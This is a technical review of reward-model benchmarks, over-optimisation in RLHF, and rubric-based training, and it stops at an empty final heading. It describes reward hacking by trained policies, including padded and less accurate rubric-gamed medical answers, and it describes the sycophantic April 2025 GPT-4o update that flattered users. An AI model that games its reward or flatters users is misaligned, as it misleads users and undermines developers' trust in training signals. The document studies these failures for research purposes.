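Many benchmarks pair a strong model's response with a weak model's, which lets a reward model succeed by recognising style. To avoid this, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to write both responses in every pair except those about harmful requests.

Each of the 129 chat prompts comes with GPT-4o's correct answer to a factual question and an altered version in which GPT-4o, given a long prompt full of examples, inserted a factual error. Human annotators checked that the original was correct and that the altered version contained an error. Each of the 529 mathematics and 228 code prompts comes with one right and one wrong solution, chosen from several samples using the known answer or a set of unit tests. The 441 safety prompts compare refusing with complying. For the 284 harmful ones, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama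 model wrote the compliant response.

Only the chat pairs are near-identical by design. Two separate attempts at a mathematics problem can differ in many harmless ways besides the mistake that makes one of them wrong, and a refusal is easy to tell from a compliant response. The overall score weights the four subjects equally, so a high safety score can raise it considerably. The best model in the original study scored 70.1% overall, with 95.7% on safety and an average of 61.5% on the other three subjects.

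Each response comes in three styles. The first is GPT-4o's ordinary answer, which is detailed and uses Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. Pairing each version of the chosen response with each version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits.

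| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Chosen: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Chosen: detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The Normal split tests fine distinctions between responses of the same style. The Hard split adds a style cue that points to the wrong response, and the Easy split adds one that points to the right response. A reward model that scored only length and formatting would get 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Normal is therefore the cleaner measure of whether a model can detect the error. The match in style isn't perfect, though, because the detailed plain-text chat responses averaged 406 tokens when wrong and 351 when right.

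One chat item is about Schrödinger's cat. The correct response explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, with a cat in a sealed box that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored this response 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the response wrong but only lowered the score to 4.47. A third response, which repeats the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

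The added clause raised the score by 0.19, while the error lowered it by 0.01. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.01 gives the correct response a 0.502 probability of winning, which is close to chance. Against the longer wrong response, that probability falls to 0.455 because the clause's effect, though small, is larger than the error's.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score of the nearly 40 reward models tested on RM-Bench, but it scored 46.6%, worse than chance, on the Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is written in a more elaborate style than the right one. Its Hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so it preferred the wrong answer about 70% of the time in those two domains. The 46.6% figure is RM-Bench's best-known result, and Liu and colleagues present it as an average across leading models, although it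 is this one model's score. The finding still holds more broadly, since the Hard scores of the top 20 models average 46.0% and only seven of them exceed 50%.

SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, one of the top 20 models, scored 69.4% on Hard but only 57.5% on Easy. It apparently scored plainer responses higher, so a good Hard score doesn't prove that a model is good at finding errors. *Patterning in Practice* reweighted the training data of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to reduce style bias. The model's Hard score rose from 42.4% to 56.6% but its Normal score slipped from 70.6% to 69.1%, so it relied less on style without getting better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones.

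Scores have since risen a lot, at least for one family of models. The table includes several Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which assign a single score in the standard way, and a model from *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), which combines three ways of condensing a response into a score. The number after each base model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
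|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 70B | 2024 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 2025 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 2025 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B with extra reversed pairs | 2025 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
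| AdaJudge, Qwen 8B | 2026 | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 |

The Skywork-Reward-V2 figures come from its developers. RM-Bench takes its prompts from public test sets, and the developers drew their training pairs from more than 40 public sources, so overlap between the two may account for some of the gain. Overlap probably doesn't explain all of it, because the Llama model also leads, by a much smaller margin, on a newer benchmark whose prompts are mostly unpublished.

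Generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict, still score lower on RM-Bench than Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which scores 92.8%. *RLBFF* (2025) reports 86.2% for its generative model and 83.6% for its scalar one. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to list the differences between two responses and decide which of them matter. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.1% overall, with 73.1% on chat, 75.9% on mathematics, 63.2% on code and 92.4% on safety. They claim to surpass every open reward model, but their comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2.

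This comparison between methods is not fair, because RIGHTDIFF used about 55,000 training examples and AdaJudge about 40,500, while Skywork-Reward-V2 used 26 million. 8-billion-parameter models trained on tens of thousands of pairs still score in the seventies. They score lowest on code, where RIGHTDIFF's 63.2% is only 13 points above chance.

Averages can hide a trade-off here too. Miao and colleagues also applied AdaJudge to Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model. Compared with the standard way of producing a score, AdaJudge raised Easy accuracy from 79.1% to 92.2% and Normal accuracy from 60.2% to 66.0%, but lowered Hard accuracy from 34.7% to 21.1%. The average rose by nearly two points, even though the model became much easier to mislead with length and formatting.

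### RewardBench 2 and equally good answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench because it asks a reward model to pick the one right response out of four, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains, and about 70% of them are unpublished questions from real users. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original.

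Skywork-Reward-V2's Llama model scored highest, at 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on finding the response that stays on topic, but only 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. The 66.3% understates how often the model ranks a pair of responses correctly, because it must rank the correct response above all three wrong ones. If its errors against the three were independent, it would rank each pair correctly about 87% of the time, since $0.87^3 \approx 0.66$.

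A sixth subset, Ties, covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and by a wider margin than separates the right answers from each other. Suppose it gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.5, "blue" 1.0 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.5. The order is correct, but "blue" beats "brown" by only 0.5 while "red" beats "blue" by 2.0. A policy optimised against these scores would gain more reward from always answering "red" than from avoiding "brown".

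Doing well elsewhere doesn't guarantee a good result on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2's Llama model has a higher overall average than LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter language-model judge, but scored 81.2% on Ties to LMUnit's 90.6%. Skywork-Reward-V2's smallest model scored 34.0%. A reward model can be sensitive to small differences whether or not they matter, and ordinary pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this because every test pair has a preferred response.

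### Missing knowledge, undertraining and noisy labels

A reward model may misjudge a close pair because it lacks the knowledge to detect the error, because it has the knowledge but was trained on too few such pairs, or because its training labels were wrong. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these causes. Meta's Llama 2 reward models, for instance, were least accurate on the pairs with the smallest labelled margin, but annotators also agreed less often about close pairs.

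Giving a reward model the correct answer directly tests whether missing knowledge is the problem. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) grouped responses by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. At small edit distances, a generative reward model gave the responses almost the same score. When the researchers gave such a model the correct answer, its scores differed clearly, and a verifier's scores differed even more. The study measured differences in score, not accuracy, but it shows that a model can separate closely worded responses when it knows the correct answer.

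More reasoning before judging can also help. JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8% on it at the low reasoning setting and 86.2% at the high one. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 89.8% on the reasoning pairs, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on the knowledge pairs. Extra reasoning can help a model find an error in a calculation, but not recall a fact it never learned. A scalar reward model scores responses without writing out any reasoning, which puts it at a disadvantage on pairs that need a calculation.

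The base model can also limit how well a reward model tells near-identical responses apart. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on several base models and two data mixtures. In mathematics, those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat even those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and neither mixture was clearly better. Scoring correctness separately from style doesn't remove this limit. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

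Undertraining has clear but smaller effects in the experiments so far. NormBT strengthens updates on pairs with a small representation distance, without changing the base model or the data. In Xie and colleagues' tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it raised Normal accuracy on RM-Bench from 59.5% to 60.7% and the Ties score from 11.2% to 14.8%. Reward models are usually trained for one pass through the data, but Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helped, and eight of their 18 best models were trained for two. This would make sense if models learn close pairs last.

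How the network condenses a response into a single vector can also matter. With the same Qwen model and HelpSteer3 pairs, Miao and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens instead of using only the last one. This raised Hard accuracy from 34.8% to 43.6% but lowered Normal accuracy from 73.9% to 72.2%, so it reduced style bias without improving error detection.

Adding some of the pairs that Skywork's developers had discarded to the training data, with their labels reversed, raised the Llama model's Normal accuracy from 95.0% to 96.9% and its Hard accuracy from 86.5% to 93.5%. This is evidence of label noise, because training on reversed labels should have lowered accuracy if the original labels had been right.

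Noise in RM-Bench's labels can't explain much of the earlier failure. One model agrees with 96.9% of the Normal labels, so few of them are likely to be wrong, unless the model learned the same errors from its training data. Missing knowledge can't explain most of the failure either. The 2024 Skywork model and its 2025 successor both started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, yet Normal accuracy rose from 74.7% to 95.0%. The Llama model apparently already contained most of the knowledge needed, or could acquire it from preference pairs. The newer dataset is both much larger and cleaner, so this comparison can't show whether the earlier model failed because of too little training or noisy labels. However, the developers found with an earlier version that adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement, which suggests that more data alone was not enough.

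### Whether the benchmarks predict policy quality

A better benchmark score is useful mainly if it leads to a better policy, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

Liu and colleagues tested RM-Bench on four reward models and the policies trained against them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy performance in mathematics, code and safety was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They call the link strong, but it accounts for only 30% of the variation, and its p-value of 0.07 is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. That p-value implies about 12 data points, which fits four policies tested in three subjects. They also used Hard accuracy for mathematics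 and safety but Normal accuracy for code, because code answers tend to share a style. Such choices can make a correlation look stronger in a small sample.

Malik and colleagues ran a much larger best-of-N test, in which they sampled 16 responses to each prompt from one policy and had 113 reward models choose among them on seven sets of tasks. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it chose. The benchmark's Factuality domain was the most predictive. Its Ties domain was less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven sets gives a reward model credit for treating equally good answers alike.

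The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks, and DPO training raised that to 60.3. Among reward models from the same model family as the policy and trained on similar prompts, very low RewardBench 2 scores were associated with worse policies. Models in this group that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO one.

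Reward models from a different line of models than the policy often failed to improve it at all, even when their benchmark scores were among the highest. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks and recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

One likely reason for the difference is how far each method moves the policy. Best-of-16 only selects from responses that the starting policy already produces, and its KL divergence from that policy is about 1.8 by the formula given earlier. PPO can move the policy towards responses it would almost never have produced before, and a fixed benchmark contains few of those. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run. A careful developer would choose that checkpoint too, but reporting it hides any decline later in training, so the experiment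 can't show whether more accurate reward models delay reward hacking.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap". It reports that its scores track both best-of-N and PPO results much better than other benchmarks do. This may be because its test matches the intended use more closely than general benchmarks do.

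*R-Align* (2026) suggests that accuracy is a poor predictor of RLHF results because a reward model can choose the right response for the wrong reason. For example, a judge that picks a correct answer only because it is longer still counts as accurate. The paper studied generative reward models, whose written reasons can be checked. Label accuracy was only weakly correlated with policy performance after RLHF, while a measure that also considered whether the reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.947 on HelpSteer3.

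## How optimisation turns reward errors into reward hacking

Training shifts a policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including kinds that are rare in the preference data. A reward model can therefore rank held-out pairs accurately and still score much of the trained policy's output incorrectly.

### Why the policy moves towards rare responses

The policy that maximises the usual objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, gives each response the probability

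$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the response's probability under the starting model, multiplied by an exponential of its score and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Raising a response's score by $\beta$ multiplies its weight by about 2.7.

Suppose that one unusual kind of response makes up 1 in 10,000 of the starting model's answers, and that the reward model scores it one point above everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, its weight relative to the others grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it makes up 69% of the optimal policy's answers. A dataset of 80,000 pairs sampled from the starting model would contain only about 16 such responses, so most of the policy's answers would depend on a score learned from very few examples.

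Developers want the policy to learn to produce rare, excellent answers reliably, but if the reward model wrongly gives a bad answer a high score, the policy learns to produce that answer just as reliably. In practice, training does not fully reach the optimal policy, because developers stop early and reinforcement learning can only make responses more likely if the policy samples them.

### Gold reward rises and then falls

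In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised a policy against each one. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept rising.

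Simple formulas fitted these curves well. Writing $\kappa$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the change in gold reward was

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}=\kappa\,(a-b\,\kappa),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=\kappa\,(a-b\ln\kappa)$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. The coefficient $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ describes how quickly errors eat into it. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $\kappa = a/2b$ and is back where it started at four times the peak's KL divergence. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Halving $b$ would double the height of the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at N = 60,000, so it made a real prediction and wasn't only a description of curves they had already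 seen.

More data also raised the peak gold reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped only when the added comparisons were new rather than repeats. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Random error alone doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A policy that gains one point of score then gains half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward never goes down. For it to fall, the errors must generally get worse in the region the policy moves into. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy leaves the reward model's training distribution.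 Like Zhao, they give the example of a reward model that keeps rewarding longer answers. Their experiments didn't test this explanation directly.

A KL penalty didn't solve the problem in their reinforcement learning runs. It made the policy stop changing sooner but didn't raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so the effect was like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

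*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence with a newer model and a real preference dataset. They trained a Gemma policy with 2 billion parameters against a reward model built on UltraFeedback data. The reward model's score kept rising while the policy won less often against its starting model, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as judge. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score and raised the win rate. Stopping training early would have the same effect.

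DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it also over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the over-optimisation formula from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. Correcting for length changed the tradeoff between KL divergence and win rate but didn't stop win rates from declining, and may have made the decline worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more heavily on length.

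Gao and colleagues' experiments may understate the problem. Their gold reward is itself a reward model, so the curves leave out any difference between the labels and what people want.

### How far a dataset lets a policy go

If more data raises the peak, developers need to know by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the gold rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in gold reward can't exceed

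$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt.

The first term in the braces limits the gain of a policy that stays close to its starting model. The second limits the gain that can come from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and they provide no information about any other responses. Even if a policy always found the best of those $2pM$ responses, its gain would grow slowly with their number, because the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

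Allowing more KL divergence than the data can support adds risk but little possible gain. The amount the data can support grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs, $M$, so doubling $M$ adds only about $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. For each trained model, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are much better established than the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

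The tests used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, not reinforcement learning. The theory also assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing anything about the quality of the responses, so it gives little indication of how much choosing pairs well could improve a dataset.

### Errors near the top of the scale

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask in *Chasing the Tail* which reward errors a policy exploits. They start from the exponential weight $e^{r/\beta}$, which grows so quickly with the score that errors about high-scoring responses should matter much more than errors about poor ones.

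Their Theorem 1 makes this precise under some strong assumptions. The theorem assumes that, for every prompt, the gold rewards of the starting model's responses are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so a response with a gold reward of 0.9 is better than 90% of what the starting model would write. The reward model's score, which the paper calls the proxy, is a function $f$ of the gold reward alone. The scores are also assumed to be uniform between 0 and 1, so $f$ can misorder responses but can't change the overall spread of scores.

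The optimal policy then has an expected gold reward of

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Here $u$ is a score, $f^{-1}(u)$ is the gold reward of the responses that receive it, and $w(u)$ is the weight on that score, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. The formula is a weighted average of gold reward, with exponentially more weight on high-scoring responses. The KL divergence depends on $\beta$ but not on $f$, so a good proxy and a bad one can be compared at the same distance from the starting model.

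The table applies the formula to four proxies. An untrained policy would have an expected gold reward of 0.5.

| Proxy | $\beta=0.1$, KL 1.30 | $\beta=0.02$, KL 2.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| Top 10% in reverse order | 0.890 | 0.919 |
| Bottom 90% in reverse order | 0.642 | 0.974 |
| Best 1% and worst 1% swapped | 0.806 | 0.590 |

A KL divergence of 1.30 is mild optimisation, about the same as choosing the best of 9 responses. The policy still draws 37% of its answers from below the top tenth of scores, so reversing the bottom 90% does great damage, while reversing the top 10% does little. At a KL divergence of 2.91, which corresponds to the best of 49, fewer than 1% of the answers come from below the top tenth, and reversing the top 10% does ten times as much damage as reversing the bottom 90%. The two errors do about equal damage at a KL divergence of 2.4.

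The paper's claim that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors at the top holds for strong optimisation but not for weak optimisation. When the proxy reverses the order of the top 10% of responses, the expected gold reward rises to about 0.925 near a KL divergence of 2.3, then falls towards 0.900, because the response that the proxy ranks first is really at the 90th percentile.

The last row uses a pattern that Zhang and colleagues don't plot. It misplaces only 2% of responses, yet under strong optimisation it removes most of the gain from training. The exponential in the formula applies to the score, not to true quality, so the dangerous region includes bad responses that the reward model overrates as well as excellent ones that it underrates. A reward model that perfectly separates excellent answers from very good ones will still fail if it gives the highest scores to a few terrible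 answers.

The least realistic assumption is that the score depends only on true quality. It means two equally good answers always get the same score, which rules out the length bias seen in real reward models. The theorem explains where errors do harm, but not how they arise in a reward model.

It also shows why random sampling gives too few useful comparisons. If a developer samples two responses to each prompt, both will be in the top tenth in only 1% of pairs, or about 800 pairs in a dataset of 80,000. A policy trained on a correct proxy at $\beta=0.02$ would draw more than 99% of its answers from that top tenth.

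### Rubrics that separate excellent answers

Sampling from a stronger model can provide more excellent responses, but it can also introduce shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on 5,000 pairs of answers to medical questions. When the pairs came from the policy's own starting model, the resulting policy won 26.8% of comparisons against a stronger version of that model, compared with 22.4% when the pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but didn't improve the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's answers. They note that other developers have used such responses successfully with millions of examples.

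Their alternative is a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric can include ideas from a stronger model's answers without rewarding their tone or layout.

GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then revised it to distinguish between two strong answers. One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and pain near the inner corner of her eye. Both answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and each earned 18 of 20 points. The revised rubric added a criterion for mentioning urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer did, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

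Zhang and colleagues compared rubric revisions based on "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a diverse pool of answers from 16 leading models. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model on each set of rubrics. The first three columns of figures show each trained model's win rate against the finished Qwen3-8B model. The last two show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of stronger or weaker responses.

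| Rubrics | General | Health | Finance | Agreement, stronger pairs | Agreement, weaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

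Ties counted as wrong, so agreement below 50% isn't worse than chance here. The cleanest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. Great pairs improved agreement on the stronger responses but not on the weaker ones, and they produced better policies in all three domains, as the theory predicts. The later rows are harder to interpret. No test used four good pairs, so some of the gain from four great pairs may come from more rounds of revision. Adding diversity improved the policies again, even though agreement on the stronger pairs fell slightly, well within sampling error.

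In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with rubrics revised only once peaked early and then declined rapidly. Policies trained with the diverse rubrics kept their gains for much longer, but over-optimisation still appeared late in training.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates, so that disagreements between two models would not obscure the rubrics' effect. This follows the logic of Gao and colleagues' gold reward, but it also means that any flaw in GPT-4.1's preferences would inflate the rubrics' apparent performance. On HealthBench, which provides a partial check, the score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the diverse ones.

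### Accurate scores that barely differ

A policy can also learn too little from a reward model that ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, or how much the scores vary across the responses a policy is likely to give to one prompt. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. One reward model scores them −0.5 and 0.5, for a variance of 0.25, and another scores them −0.05 and 0.05, for a variance of 0.0025. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second gives the policy a much weaker training signal.

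Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power of −1/3. A hundredfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time about 4.6 times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate model gives a very high score to one good response. The second proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response.

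Their experiments used ArmoRM as the gold reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. They built one reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 and ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. After the same amount of training, the perfectly accurate model improved the policy's gold reward significantly less than the ordinary ones.

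For the first couple of epochs, training on an ordinary reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. But in longer runs with the ordinary model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Higher reward variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward model is accurate. Four public reward models were tested on several policies, and training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most. But the model was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise to match.

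Over the first epoch, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, but this is misleading because the comparison included a perfectly accurate model designed to learn slowly. These figures come from only a handful of reward models.

The mix of training pairs affected both accuracy and variance. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback responses correctly but only 58.7% of the policy's own. The one trained only on the policy's responses ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback responses and 66.0% of the policy's own correctly, and had twice the variance. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's responses tended to cause reward hacking. Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that gives one policy's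 answers clearly different scores may give another's nearly the same score. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues found that high-scoring reward models often failed to improve policies from a different model family.

Best-of-N, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however close together the scores are.

Fu and colleagues shrink the differences among high scores by replacing the score $r$ with $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of a response from the starting model. Going from 0 to 2 points above the reference adds 0.38 to the reward, but going from 4 to 6 points above it adds only 0.02. The policy learns quickly at first, and then extreme scores add little reward, whether or not those scores are correct. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the method's win rate was at least 5 percentage points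 higher than that of any alternative they tested. They expect reward hacking to appear eventually if training continues, but the flatter reward gives developers more time to stop before it does. The method has the drawback that Razin and colleagues describe, because a policy that already writes very good answers will learn slowly from rewards that are all close to 1.

### Rubrics that reward adding things

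Rubrics avoid some of the problems of preference pairs, but they can also be skewed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding something, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. Some skew is hard to avoid, because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong.

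With those weights, a response that failed every criterion about what to avoid would lose at most 8.6% of the available reward. It could make up that loss by meeting about a tenth more of the criteria about what to include, which a policy can do by writing longer answers that cover more.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical prompts, using a strong language model to check its answers against rubrics. Three leading models then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

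During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. These changes fit the idea that skewed rubrics caused the decline, but the evidence is correlational because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once.

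Their results make HealthBench a less convincing independent check on rubric training. Its criteria have a similar skew, with 76.1% of the weight on including things. The medical policy's HealthBench score was still rising at the last checkpoint, even though judges without a rubric preferred the starting model. The HealthBench gains in *Chasing the Tail* could therefore show only that the answers became more complete, not that they were better overall.

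A weak checker adds its own errors. When GPT-4o-mini checked the medical criteria, all three judges rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. In the rejected cases, the response typically met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or discussed the right topic without making the required point. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger checker, the judges rejected 15% to 21%, with no upward trend. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise reports that verifiers for reasoning tasks were more resistant to reward hacking than generative reward models. However, such verifiers only work on tasks whose answers can be checked with a program or against a reference solution.

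### The GPT-4o update

A skewed reward affected a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that such feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

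This depends on which answers users approve of. Having many more thumbs-up than thumbs-down ratings wouldn't cause it by itself, because that adds the same constant to every score. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 below an honest one on the main reward and 0.8 above it on the ratings. Its total score is then 0.3 higher, and with $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy makes the ratio of the flattering answer's probability to the honest one's about 20 times what it was in the starting model. Without the ratings, the ratio would be about 150 times smaller than in the starting model.

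OpenAI didn't publish how much weight it gave each reward signal or a test of each change on its own, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Offline evaluations and trials with a small share of users looked good before the launch, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

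## Choosing which pairs to train on

One remedy for a skewed preference dataset is to leave part of it out, but researchers disagree about which part. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) dropped the pairs with the smallest reward gaps and got better policies. Qi and colleagues kept only the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and their reward models did almost as well as models trained on all the pairs. Both groups tested their method on HH-RLHF, so different datasets can't fully explain the disagreement.

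### Easy by one measure, hard by another

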